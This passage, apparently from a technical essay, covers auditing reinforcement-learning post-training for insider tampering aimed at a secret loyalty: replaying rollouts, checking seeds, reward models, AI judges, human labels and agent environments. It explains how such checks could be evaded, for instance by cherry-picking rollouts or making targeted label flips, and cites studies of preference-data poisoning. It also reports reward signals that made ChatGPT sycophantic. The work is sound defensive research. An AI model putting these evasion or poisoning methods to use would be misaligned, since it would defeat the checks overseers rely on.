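They then fed the logged tokens back through the engine's original schedule. Every log-probability matched exactly in all 195 test settings, including some where the batch shrank as responses finished. The match failed when they used a different attention kernel, or when they replayed requests from a batch of two or more one at a time. The log therefore has to record the attention kernel, which requests were in each batch, and the order of the steps.

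The replay took 0.86 to 0.96 times as long as generating the rollouts, so it saves the auditor very little time. It's also awkward for spot checks, because checking one rollout means replaying every other rollout that shared its batch. But it lets the original team keep its fast kernels.

Lu and colleagues' engine makes this easier than usual because it starts a group of requests together and lets no others join until the group has finished. Most engines admit new requests continuously, which would make the schedule much longer to record. Lu and colleagues also report results for only one small model.

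A matching replay shows that the logged log-probabilities are right, but it doesn't show that the seed produced those tokens. If the log contains the seeds, the auditor can check this too by repeating each random draw with the exact probabilities.

Lu and colleagues also trained a version that ignored the mismatch, and its accuracy was nearly the same, at 77.0 percent against 77.2. Its rollouts had at most 512 tokens, and the mismatch grows with length, so this result doesn't contradict the collapses in longer runs. But a team training on short answers may see little reason to fix the mismatch.

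### Re-scoring the logged tokens

The check that takes the least compute is to re-score each logged rollout and compare the log-probabilities with the recorded ones. Small differences are normal, so the auditor has to decide how large a difference to allow.

Checking only the average log-probability is a weak test. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) generated text with a degraded copy of a model and adjusted its sampling temperature (how randomly it chooses tokens) until the average matched the real model's. The test then did little better than chance at telling the two models apart.

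Another approach compares the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes for each token. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the engine record the 128 largest values in the last layer once every 32 tokens, because rounding affects large values least. Each record takes 258 bytes. The checker recomputes the values and rejects the rollout if more than 38 of the 128 differ noticeably in size, or if the finer digits differ too much on average.

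In honest tests with different GPUs and kernels, at most 28 values differed. The test also detected secret instructions in the prompt. A short instruction to praise tacos in every answer made at least 67 values differ. An insider could slant rollouts the same way, by giving the policy an instruction and leaving it out of the log.

Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no misses in tests with different models, prompts and numerical precision, but they warn that a slightly fine-tuned model is much harder to detect. An insider who sampled from a lightly altered copy of the policy might therefore pass the check.

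*INTELLECT-2* (2025) used this method during a reinforcement-learning run on computers in many places. Separate validators checked the rollouts with TOPLOC before the trainer used them, and checking was much faster than generating. An internal team could do the same, and would then catch a false rollout before it affected the weights.

Karvonen and colleagues point out a more basic weakness of activations. Someone could write any text, run the correct model over it and record genuine activations. The check would pass because it shows only that the model processed the text. An insider could likewise write a rollout by hand and then compute its log-probabilities, although clumsy text would be detectable by its low probability.

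Karvonen and colleagues' solution is to check the random draw. Many engines choose a token by adding random noise to the model's raw score for each candidate and taking the highest total:

total = raw score + temperature × noise

The seed determines the noise, so an auditor with the seed can compute the totals again. The measure of suspicion is how far the logged token falls short of the winner:

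gap = highest total − logged token's total

Suppose the temperature is 1, and the raw scores are 2.0 for "fair" and 1.5 for "best". If the seed gives noise of 0.1 and 0.9, the totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the engine should have written "best". If the log has "fair", the gap is 0.3, which is much more than rounding usually explains, though a gap of 0.001 would be unremarkable.

In honest runs, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly, and where they didn't, usually only two or three tokens were possible. Karvonen and colleagues set the threshold to allow false alarms on 1 percent of honest batches. They tested two 8-billion-parameter models and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

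| Deviation | Tokens needed to detect it reliably in the 8-billion-parameter models |
|---|---|
| Wrong seed, or weights reduced to 4 bits | About 100–500 |
| Cached values reduced to 8 bits | About 1,000–5,000 |

Rollouts from Qwen3-30B-A3B were harder to check. When the honest runs came from several types of GPU, the standard score couldn't reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0. With a few thousand tokens, it could do so when the checker used the same hardware and software as the original run, which an auditor inside the company can usually arrange.

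A false-alarm rate of 1 percent is still high for a large run. If the auditor scored each of 4,096 rollouts separately, the test would flag about 41 genuine ones at every update. The auditor could set a stricter threshold, or regenerate the flagged rollouts exactly if the engine allows it. Averaging over the whole update would avoid the false alarms but could hide a few forged rollouts among thousands of genuine ones.

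Batch-invariant engines remove the need for a threshold. In Detent's tests, re-scoring all 512 rollouts from each model gave exactly the recorded log-probabilities, so a single differing bit would have been evidence of a problem. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) instead uses proofs of randomly chosen layers, for models of up to 70 billion parameters. Both of its authors work for TrueOpen, a company that plans to use the method in its product.

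### Rollouts that never reached the log

A rollout can pass every check so far even if an insider picked it from a large number of genuine ones. Suppose only 5 percent of the policy's responses favour a certain firm. If the insider samples 160 responses to a prompt, about eight will favour it, enough to make up half of a group of 16. All of them came from the policy, with real seeds and correct log-probabilities, so they would pass even a check that regenerates them bit for bit.

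To prevent this, the original team has to give up the freedom to choose seeds. Before the run, it can commit to one master seed and a rule for deriving the others:

rollout seed = hash(master seed, update number, prompt number, sample number)

Each rollout then has exactly one valid seed. If the insider doesn't like sample 7 and draws it again with the same seed and the same repeatable engine, the response will be the same. Using another seed breaks the rule, and the auditor can see that without running the model.

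The master seed should come from outside the team, for example from a public randomness beacon. Otherwise an insider could try several seeds and keep the most useful one, although choosing one seed for a whole run would give them little control over individual rollouts.

The auditor also needs a record of every rollout. If the recipe specifies 16 rollouts for each of 256 prompts, the log must contain all 4,096, numbered in order, including any that crashed, timed out or were too long. If the recipe has a rule for discarding some rollouts, the auditor can apply it to the full set and check that the original run discarded the same ones. If the recipe generates extra rollouts and keeps those that finish first, the log must include the unfinished ones and record when each one stopped.

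In verl's mode, each request's seed depends on which copy of the engine handles it, so the auditor also has to check which copy handled each request. A seed tied to the prompt and sample number would be simpler.

Seeds are most useful with an engine that reproduces its output exactly. If the auditor has to allow for rounding, an insider can still choose between tokens that are nearly tied. Each choice would look like a rounding difference, and a rollout of 10,000 tokens could contain up to 200 of them at the match rate that Karvonen and colleagues report. Always choosing the token less likely to win would probably raise the mismatch rate, but doing so only a few times might not.

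### Rollouts that span several versions of the weights

In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the policy finishes all its rollouts before the trainer changes the weights. Large runs often work asynchronously, with the engine generating new rollouts while the trainer updates the policy. INTELLECT-2 worked this way throughout. A rollout can then be one or more versions behind the weights it helps to train. Some systems, such as Cursor's, also replace the weights in the middle of rollouts, so a single rollout can contain tokens from several versions.

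The auditor has to score each token with the version of the weights that produced it. For a rollout that began under version 40 and ended under version 42, the log must record the tokens at which the engine changed weights. Those points depend on how fast the machines were running, so the auditor can't work them out from the seed. When regenerating the rollout, the auditor has to switch weights at the logged positions.

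After loading version 41, an engine may keep the cached values that version 40 computed for the earlier tokens, or it may recompute them. If it keeps them, a single pass with version 41 over the whole text won't reproduce the logged probabilities. The auditor has to run version 40 over the first part, keep its cached values, and then load version 41 for the rest. The log must therefore record whether the engine kept or recomputed the cached values.

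The auditor doesn't have to get the old weights from the original team, because replaying the updates produces every version in turn. The auditor can check each rollout when the replay reaches the version that generated it. If a rollout spans three versions, the auditor has to wait until the replay has produced all three.

Version labels are hard to verify by re-scoring with ordinary engines. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* found that the typical rounding mismatch in a token's log-probability was 65 to 96 percent as large as the typical effect of one training update. The auditor can therefore hardly tell from a single token whether version 40 or version 41 produced it. Adding up evidence over a long rollout may help, but an exact engine would largely settle the question.

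### Mixture-of-experts routing

In a mixture-of-experts model, a rounding difference can make the router send a token to a different expert (a group of weights) during sampling as well as training. In some designs, each expert can accept only a limited number of tokens at a time, so other requests in the batch can also make a token go to a different expert or skip one, even without a rounding difference.

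Having the trainer reuse the router's choices from sampling reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it. In the Unimatch experiments, combining this method with several other corrections still left 27 to 56 percent of the original difference between the engines. Two trainer runs on the same rollouts with the same recorded choices differed by nearly as much.

An insider could also falsify the recorded routing choices. If the auditor follows them without checking, a false record could send tokens through experts that the router would never have picked, and the replay would reproduce the resulting update. The auditor should therefore compute the router's scores and check that each recorded expert scored high enough to be selected, or fell short by no more than rounding error.

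The auditor can use an exact engine to recompute the choices and compare them directly. Detent and Unimatch both gave results that matched bit for bit on Qwen3-30B-A3B, and Unimatch did so even when the experts were on different GPUs. The largest model in either set of tests had 70 billion parameters and no experts, while open mixture-of-experts models such as Kimi K2.5 have more than a trillion parameters.

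## Checking rewards from models, graders and people

As in the toy run, replaying the weight updates doesn't detect altered rewards, and neither does regenerating the rollouts. The auditor therefore has to check where each reward came from, which is easiest when a program assigned it and hardest when a person did.

### How a small change in reward can alter a model

In the toy run, the advantage was a rollout's reward minus the mean of its group. Some recipes also divide this by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and then even a tiny bonus can have a large effect. Suppose 16 rollouts all solve a task and earn a reward of 1, but an altered grader adds 0.01 to the eight that praise a certain firm. The mean rises to 1.005, a change that would barely show on a chart of average reward. But every reward is now 0.005 from the mean, and the standard deviation is also 0.005, so the advantages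 are +1 and −1, the same as if eight rollouts had earned 1 and the other eight had earned 0.

Many recipes limit the size of each update, but Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Audit-First VAPO* that such limits can only shrink an update that goes in the wrong direction, not reverse it.

OpenAI has described two cases in which rewards changed a model by accident. In one, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to an additional reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which helped weaken the main reward signal. Evaluations before release had generally looked good. An auditor in such a case would need each signal's score and weight, because the total reward doesn't show which signal was responsible.

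The other case, described in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), began with a much narrower reward. One signal was meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, but it also favoured metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. That personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. During training, mentions of the creatures grew by nearly the same proportion in responses with and without the personality. OpenAI also found many examples mentioning them in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause.

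OpenAI compared how each reward signal scored rollouts from the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin", and found that the Nerdy signal gave higher scores to rollouts with those words in 76.2 percent of the datasets. An auditor could run the same comparison for thousands of names of companies, politicians and the developer's own executives, so they wouldn't have to guess the principal first.

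Developers can also shift a model's behaviour broadly on purpose by training it on a narrow set of rewards. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained a model on an ordinary reinforcement-learning mixture plus a small fraction of conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The model did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 evaluations. None of this work involved a loyalty, but it suggests that an insider might not need to alter many rewards.

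### Program graders

Test suites and programs that check mathematical answers are the easiest graders to audit. Before the run, the original team commits to the grader's code, its test cases and reference answers, the library versions and the time limits. The auditor runs the same code on the logged rollouts and compares the scores. Rescoring takes little compute compared with generating rollouts, so the auditor can usually check every score rather than a sample.

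Time limits can cause mismatches even without tampering. If a rollout's code took 9.9 seconds under a 10-second limit, it may fail on a slower machine. Logging the running time lets the auditor separate these cases from other mismatches. If a grader inspects files that an agent left behind, the auditor has to restore those files before re-running the grader.

Hu, Hu and colleagues' system stores each decision with a hash of its source, its place in the order and its output, so that a replay can check all three. They note that a match confirms only that the program ran the same way. If an insider had changed the expected answers in a few tests before the commitment, the re-run would give the same false rewards. The auditor can look for such changes by scoring a sample with a second grader written by someone else and checking whether the disagreements concentrate on one subject.

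A few grading errors are weak evidence of tampering, because honest graders make them too. Hu, Hu and colleagues used a second grader to settle doubtful cases and skipped the update when the two disagreed. In one experiment on school mathematics, about 7 percent of the updates they applied still went in the wrong direction.

### Reward models

A reward model learns from preference labels by minimising this loss on each pair of responses:

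loss = −log σ(score of preferred response − score of other response)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference between the scores into a probability that a person would prefer the first response. The auditor has to check both the scores the reward model gave during the run and how it came to give them.

To check the scores, the auditor runs a hashed copy of the reward model over the logged rollouts, which takes one pass per rollout and no sampling. Batching affects rounding, and Hu, Huang and colleagues avoid this in verl by scoring one response at a time. An auditor who accepts small differences should judge them against the spread of scores within each group. A difference of 0.01 hardly matters in a group whose scores range over 5 points, but it could change the ranking in a group whose scores range over 0.02.

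If a model scores its own rollouts, as DeepSeek-V4's specialists sometimes did, the grader changes with every update, so the auditor has to score each rollout with the version that scored it originally.

To check the reward model itself, the auditor replays its training from the labels, as it would a fine-tuning run. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, describes several details that such a replay would depend on. The reward model started from the supervised fine-tuned model, so an auditor would have to replay that stage first. Labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. OpenAI kept all the pairs for a prompt together in training, because the reward model overfitted when the pairs were shuffled. After training, OpenAI shifted all the scores by a constant so that answers written by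 people averaged zero. To reproduce the scores, the auditor would therefore need the grouping and the constant as well as the labels.

The auditor can also test the reward model for favouritism by replacing one firm's name with a rival's in logged rollouts and scoring them again. This works best on rollouts whose accuracy doesn't depend on which firm is named.

If both replays match, the rewards follow correctly from the labels, and the remaining question is whether the labels are genuine.

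### AI judges and written principles

To repeat an AI judge's verdicts, the auditor needs the judge's weights, the full prompt with its rubric or written principles, the sampling settings and the order in which the responses appeared. If the developer ran the judge on its own machines with a batch-invariant engine, the auditor can reproduce each verdict exactly.

An insider could change a line of the rubric instead of a verdict, and the re-run would apply the altered line again. The auditor should read the rubric and compare it with the version the company approved. If a line's purpose is unclear, the auditor can remove the line, judge a sample of rollouts again, and see which scores change.

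Many developers reach their judge through an outside service, which makes exact reproduction much harder. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, sent the same comparisons ten times to four judges on Google's cloud platform, with the model version fixed and the temperature set to 0. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13 percent of its verdicts on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5 and 10 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9 percent, mostly on a small set of close comparisons. Higher temperatures make judges less consistent. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites studies in which judges repeated more than 95 percent of their verdicts at temperature 0, but as few as 70 percent at temperature 1.

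The auditor can still learn something from the direction of the changes. If the judge hasn't changed, the old and new verdicts are two draws from the same distribution, so changes in both directions should be equally common. Suppose the auditor repeats 10,000 comparisons between an answer that favours a firm and one that doesn't, and 5 percent of the verdicts change. About 250 should move towards the firm and 250 away from it, give or take about 11. If an insider had altered 50 verdicts in the firm's favour, most of those would change back. The auditor would see about 300 changes away from the firm and 250 towards it, which is just enough to look suspicious.

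Changing the judge's version causes much larger differences. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compares earlier and later versions of Claude Opus and Gemini as reviewers of research papers. The share of papers they accepted fell by 52 and 53 percentage points, while running the same version again changed the verdict on at most five papers. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested five version changes on student essays, and all five shifted the scores, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale.

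Adding or subtracting points may not correct for such a shift, because the new version may also rank the answers differently. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared neighbouring versions of three open models on research proposals. One new version of Mistral gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score, and 59 percent of the proposals in the top 30 percent changed. Across the models, the best single conversion from old scores to new ones removed less than 8 percent of the variation between individual proposals.

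A model name doesn't guarantee a particular version either. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) warns that services that pass requests on to several providers may run the same named model at different numerical precisions and switch providers without notice. The paper's experiments fix the provider, turn off automatic switching, and record which provider answered each request.

The right version of the judge may also be gone by the time of the audit. An older Gemini model became unavailable during Ayyagari's study, and Claude Sonnet 4 began refusing requests halfway through Sunkavalli's. The original team's safest choice is a judge whose weights the company can keep. If the team has to use an outside service, it should save every request and response word for word, and send the judge a fixed set of test items at regular intervals. Sunkavalli found that 20 essays were enough to detect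 four of the five version changes. Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 calls, which can also show whether the ranking has changed or the judge has stopped telling good answers from bad ones.

These measures help show whether the judge changed during the run, but they can't bring back a judge that no longer exists. If the original is gone, the auditor has to use a different judge, and disagreement between two different judges is much weaker evidence of tampering than disagreement between two runs of the same one.

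### Why people give different labels the second time

Human preference labels are the least repeatable source of rewards. An older, often-cited figure comes from the InstructGPT paper, in which the labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. A separate group who produced no training data agreed 77.3 percent of the time. More recent figures are similar. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals comparing work from their own occupations agreed 71 percent of the time. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) reports about 80 percent for legal questions.

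People don't always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart, and preferred the same response 68 percent of the time. They did so 73.9 percent of the time when they had first found one response much better, and 58.6 percent when they had found it only slightly better.

| Source | Who judged | Agreement |
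|---|---|---|
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) | Labellers of the training data | 72.6% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) | Separate labellers | 77.3% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) | Professionals judging work in their field | 71% |
| *LegalRewardBench* (2026) | Double-blind check of legal answers | About 80% |
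| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) | The same people after three days | 68% |

Published agreement can be higher when a team removes disagreements first. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement, after dropping outlying labels and pairs on which people disagreed strongly. An auditor who compared raw new labels with this filtered set would find lower agreement even if nobody had tampered with the set.

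The original raters may also have left. More than 6,400 people worked on HelpSteer3-Preference through two companies. One company's raters often gave strong judgements, while the other's more often rated one response only slightly better than the other. Wang and colleagues suggest that the raters' training or the difficulty of the prompts may have differed. An auditor who hires a different company could mistake such a difference for tampering.

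The instructions given to raters also change. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labellers to prioritise helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. An auditor who gave new raters the later instructions would get different labels, especially for harmful requests. User ratings, such as OpenAI's thumbs-up signal, are even harder to repeat because the auditor can't put the same user back in the same conversation.

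### How many flipped labels a new sample can reveal

Suppose two honest raters normally agree 73 percent of the time, and the auditor collects new labels for 2,000 randomly chosen pairs. The standard error of the measured agreement is:

√(0.73 × 0.27 / 2,000) = 0.0099, or about 1 percentage point

If an insider has flipped a random fraction f of the original labels, a flipped label agrees with the new rater only when the original would have disagreed, which is 27 percent of the time. The expected agreement is therefore:

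(1 − f) × 73% + f × 27% = 73% − f × 46 points

A drop of two standard errors, or about 2 points, corresponds to f = 2/46, so flipped labels start to become visible at roughly 4 percent of the set. At that level, the auditor has only about an even chance of seeing a drop that large. The auditor's chance reaches 95 percent only if the insider flipped nearly 8 percent.

This also assumes that the auditor knows the normal rate is 73 percent. They can measure it by having two new raters label each pair and checking how often they agree. Doing so doubles the number of labels and raises the threshold to about 5 percent.

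A larger sample helps only slowly, because halving the threshold takes four times as many labels.

| New labels | Standard error, in points | Flipped share at two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.99 | 4.3% |
| 8,000 | 0.50 | 2.2% |
| 40,000 | 0.22 | 1.0% |
| 150,000 | 0.11 | 0.5% |

HelpSteer3-Preference has about 40,000 pairs. Even relabeling every pair once in a set that size would not reveal that half a percent of the labels had been flipped. Expert comparisons in GDPval took more than an hour each on average, and at that rate 2,000 labels would take one person about a year of full-time work.

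*SAFER* (2025) cites one study that planted a backdoor through DPO by poisoning only 0.5 percent of the preference data, and another that manipulated models by flipping 0.3 percent of the labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) also cites attacks that flip a small, carefully chosen subset of the labels. But it mentions a theoretical result that an attacker who adds new data, rather than flipping existing labels, may need a large amount of it. It is still unknown how many labels an attacker would have to corrupt to give a model a secret loyalty.

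### Small targeted changes

An insider could avoid detection by a random sample. For example, suppose 200 of 100,000 pairs each contain a fair response about a certain firm and a slanted response that favours it. If 84 percent of people prefer the fair response, two raters will agree about 73 percent of the time, as before. Honest labels would favour the fair response in 168 pairs and the slanted one in 32. A reward model that fitted these 200 labels exactly would score the fair response higher by log(168/32) = 1.66.

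Now the insider flips 100 of the 168 labels, leaving 68 for the fair response and 132 against it. The gap becomes log(68/132) = −0.66, so the reward model now scores the slanted response higher. A real reward model would also learn from the other 99,800 pairs, which might shift its scores back towards the fair response. The insider has changed only 0.1 percent of the labels, so a random sample of 2,000 would contain about two flipped labels, and the measured agreement would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

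If the auditor instead gets new labels for all 200 pairs about this firm, about 168 will favour the fair response, compared with 68 in the log. Chance would normally produce a difference of about 7, or 15 at most. Sampling by topic therefore reveals the tampering with a tenth as many new labels, and would start to reveal it once about 15 labels had been flipped.

Choosing the topic is difficult. The auditor can start with people and organisations that might want the model to be secretly loyal to them, and compare each with its rivals. The auditor could also have an AI judge label the whole set, then flag topics where its labels differ from those in the log mostly in one direction. With 500 topics and a threshold of two standard errors, about 23 would be flagged by chance, so people would have to label the flagged topics again.

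How well an AI judge can do this depends on the subject. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) took a set of legal preference pairs labelled by AI judges and rebuilt it with other judges' annotations. The preferred answer stayed the same in 91.7 percent of the pairs and switched in only 1.2 percent. On GDPval's professional work, an automated grader agreed with experts 66 percent of the time, not far below the experts' agreement with each other. But in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an AI judge predicted users' choices between personalised and ordinary answers only 59.6 percent of the time, and AI judges chose the personalised answer much more often than users did. Comparing similar topics helps with such biases, because a judge's general taste should affect its judgments about two rival firms in much the same way.

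An insider may also choose labels by something other than topic, such as style of argument. *SAFER* uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into more recognisable features, to find which features of a response affect a reward model's scores. An auditor could group the pairs by these features and check the groups in the same way.

Reading the training data is less useful here than it is for fine-tuning examples. The monitor that Lamerton and Roger tested looked for worrying text, but flipping a preference label doesn't change the text of either response. The auditor also has to give the monitor the label and ask it whether a reasonable person might have chosen that label.

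### Checking where the labels came from

Since new labels can't reproduce the old ones, much of the audit has to rely on records of how the original team collected its labels. If the labelling company digitally signs each label when the rater submits it, nobody at the developer can change the label later without invalidating the signature. This doesn't help if the rater was dishonest or somebody changed the label before the company signed it.

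The signed record should include both responses, their order on the screen, the rater's choice, the time, a code for the rater, and the exact instructions the rater saw. Some research datasets already keep much of this. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref, in which a pool of 227 raters gave each of 10,461 pairs four separate labels and recorded how strongly they preferred one response. For HelpSteer3-Preference, raters also explained each choice in a sentence or two. These explanations make a flipped label harder to hide, because an insider would have to rewrite the explanation too.

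Times and rater codes help the auditor look for innocent explanations. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that working conditions may systematically shift a rater's labels. If a group of strange labels all came from the end of long shifts, tiredness might explain them. Some inconsistency is normal, so a few contradictions don't make a rater suspicious. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that, in two public datasets, the typical rater sometimes gave very different scores to similar prompts and responses.

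The auditor also needs the labels the original team left out. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of its 972 main judgements, for reasons such as failed attention checks. An insider could use a step like this to remove honest but inconvenient labels.

Under the rule that Wang and colleagues used, one missing label can remove a pair of responses from the training data. They collected three to five labels per pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and kept the three that agreed most. If the highest and lowest of those three differed by more than 2, they dropped the pair. Suppose five raters give −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3. The rule keeps −2, −2 and −1, so the first response wins. If an insider hides one of the −2 labels, the highest and lowest of any three remaining labels differ by at least 4, so the rule drops the pair. An auditor who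 has all the raw labels can reapply the rule and see that the pair should have stayed.

If one group of raters looks suspicious, the auditor can retrain the reward model without that group's labels and score the logged rollouts again. If the scores favored a certain firm before and no longer do, the preference probably came from that group. The auditor should also retrain without other groups of the same size, to see how much the scores normally change.

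The InstructGPT team ran a similar experiment for a different purpose. They divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the held-out group's choices 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for the labellers they were trained on. Leaving out an honest group therefore makes a small difference. A group can have unusual preferences without having been bribed, so the auditor would still need to look at the individual labels.

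### Protecting the raters

One objection to keeping these detailed records is that they could expose the people who made the labels. Raters may have judged sensitive material, and an attacker who knows their names can bribe or threaten them, which could make tampering easier.

This is a good argument against giving raters' names to the original team or publishing them, but the auditor rarely needs names. A fixed code for each rater is enough to find all of that rater's labels or to retrain without them. The labelling company can keep the list matching codes to people and sign the labels on the raters' behalf.

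Even if identified only by a code, a specialist may be easy to recognise from the subject, the working hours or the wording of an explanation. Before releasing GDPval's tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues removed information that could identify their experts. For an audit, it is probably better to keep the full record under restricted access and remove such details only from copies that leave the company, because the auditor might need them as evidence.

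Codes also let one person pose as many raters. Somebody has to confirm that each code belongs to a different real person, for example by checking the labelling company's payment records. A third party could do this and tell the auditor only whether the codes are genuine.

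## Replaying environments and tools

When a model trains as an agent, its rollouts contain text that the model didn't write. The model issues a command, a tool runs it, and the tool's output goes into the context before the model continues. If one output differs from the original run, everything after it can change, even if the inference engine is perfectly repeatable. This makes agent training the hardest part of post-training to repeat, and companies now do a lot of it. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that training needed millions of sandboxes (isolated machines or containers in which agents act) at once.

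### Why the replies differ

Timing is one cause. As with program graders, a command that finishes within its time limit on a lightly loaded machine may time out on a busy one. Hu and colleagues exclude tool use from verl's repeatable mode because its run times vary.

Time limits on whole rollouts add to the problem. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of up to nine agents under a time limit that rose from two hours to just over five. A slow server could have cut some rollouts short, so they calculated each agent's elapsed time from a fixed model of how long each step takes instead of measuring it.

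Agents or programs that run at the same time can also interfere with each other. If two agents write to the same file, the result depends on which finishes last. Zarov and colleagues had to fix clashes over shared files, counters or graders in 24 environments.

Websites and online services change between runs. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) points out that many sites also vary their replies on purpose, by personalising pages, testing versions on different visitors, limiting how often a visitor can return, or blocking suspected bots.

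In some environments, another model plays the user. If an outside company hosts that model, its replies can vary even at temperature 0, for the same reasons the policy's can. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore measures how often an agent's actions match on replay instead of guaranteeing an exact match. A local model did replay exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed seed.

### Five tool calls, run twice

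Suppose an agent has to fix a function that reads dates. It has the five tools that Li, Wang and colleagues gave their coding agents in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), and it uses each one once. An auditor later sends the same five calls to a fresh copy of the environment.

| Call | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. View the file | Shows 80 lines of code | The same |
| 2. Run a shell command to install a time-zone library | Installs version 2.3 | Installs version 2.4, which came out later |
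| 3. Run the tests | Lists two failures, "winter" and "summer" | Lists "summer" and "winter" |
| 4. Edit the file | Shows the change | The same |
| 5. Submit | Passes the hidden tests, reward 1 | The same |

The two runs first differ at call 2, because the public package index has changed. They differ again at call 3, because the test program stores the failures in a Python set, whose order can change each time the program starts. Neither difference affects the reward.

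If the policy had generated the second run with the original seed, it would have received "2.4" after call 2, which would have slightly changed the probability of every later token. It might still have run the tests next, but the summer failure would have appeared first, and the policy might then have edited a different part of the function. After that, the two rollouts would have had little in common. To test an environment, the auditor should therefore resend the recorded actions instead of sampling new ones from the policy.

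Li and colleagues prevent differences like the one at call 2 by making every installation use a frozen copy of the package index. Fixing the seed that Python uses to order sets would prevent the one at call 3.

### How many environments fail to repeat

Li and colleagues measured this on SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench, two collections of programming tasks from real software projects. They ran each task's known solution three times in separate sandboxes, with different random seeds and test orders, and dropped the task if the result of any hidden test changed between runs. This removed 6.8 percent of the tasks in SWE-Gym and 9.4 percent in SWE-rebench. Most of the dropped SWE-Gym tasks depended on the order of sets, random hashing or time-zone conversion.

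Mismatches are more common when the comparison covers everything the agent saw. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) describes resending the recorded actions from 111 rollouts on SWE-bench, a similar set of tasks. Only 80 of the rollouts, or 72 percent, matched exactly. In the others, the first mismatch typically came at step 26. It was almost always in text that a command had printed, such as a random token, and rarely in the files.

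An auditor should therefore expect many harmless mismatches in long coding rollouts. The same experiment used rules fixed in advance to mask some kinds of varying output. An auditor should also fix the masking rules in advance, because someone who writes them after seeing the mismatches could dismiss a real one as harmless.

### Feeding recorded results back

*NovaFabric* (2026) notes that people use "replay" both for running something again and for reconstructing it from a record. The auditor can do either, but the two approaches support different conclusions.

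The first remedy is to reuse the logged tool replies. This is enough to replay the weight updates exactly, since the logged rollouts already include them. Even when the loss is computed only on tokens the policy wrote, as in Zarov and colleagues' work, the probabilities of those tokens depend on the replies, so the log has to preserve the replies exactly as the policy read them, including any truncation.

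With a repeatable engine, the auditor can also have the policy generate the rollout again and answer its tool calls from the log. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) sets out four conditions for this kind of replay:

1. The task, starting state, code and settings are the same.
2. The agent's own software behaves the same way when it gets the same inputs.
3. The log contains every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the agent.
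4. Before returning a recorded result, the replay program checks that the agent has made the same request at the same point.

The fourth condition matters because stored replies are of little use once the agent makes a different request, as *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) also warns. In an audit, a request that doesn't match the record is itself a finding, and the auditor should investigate it before continuing.

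The second and third conditions are easy to break by accident, for instance if the agent's software reads the current time without logging it. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a replay system with a permissive mode that allows such violations and a strict mode in which the replay fails and the system identifies the event responsible. An auditor should use a strict mode.

Developers may already keep much of the necessary log. *DeepSeek-V4* describes an ordered record of every command and its result for each sandbox. When training resumes after another job interrupts it, DeepSeek's system returns the stored results of completed commands instead of running them again, because running some commands twice would cause errors.

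However, this remedy doesn't check whether the t`results` were accurate when they were recorded. If an insider changed a search tool to leave out bad news about a certain firm, the policy's rollouts would still be genuine responses to what it read, and every update would replay exactly. Recorded results offer more protection against later edits to the log, because changing a tool reply would change the log-probabilities of the tokens that follow it, and an exact engine would reveal the mismatch. But a log can't reveal an input that nobody declared or captured. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) states this limit explicitly for its own system.

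### Restoring a snapshot and resending the actions

In the second remedy, the auditor tests the record by restoring a saved copy of the environment, sending the recorded actions in order, and comparing each reply with the log. At the end, the auditor also compares the files and runs the grader. If a reply differs for a harmless reason, the auditor can note it and continue, because the later actions are already recorded.

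Replay requires environments that can be restored. Li and colleagues define this to mean that any fixed sequence of actions has the same distribution of outcomes after a restore as it had from the original state. In a deterministic environment, the resulting states are identical. Software repositories, terminal tasks, games, simulators and self-contained databases can usually meet this condition. Live websites, outside services and real users can't, because the company has no way to return them to an earlier state.

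The snapshot has to contain everything that could affect a later reply:

- the files, including installed packages;
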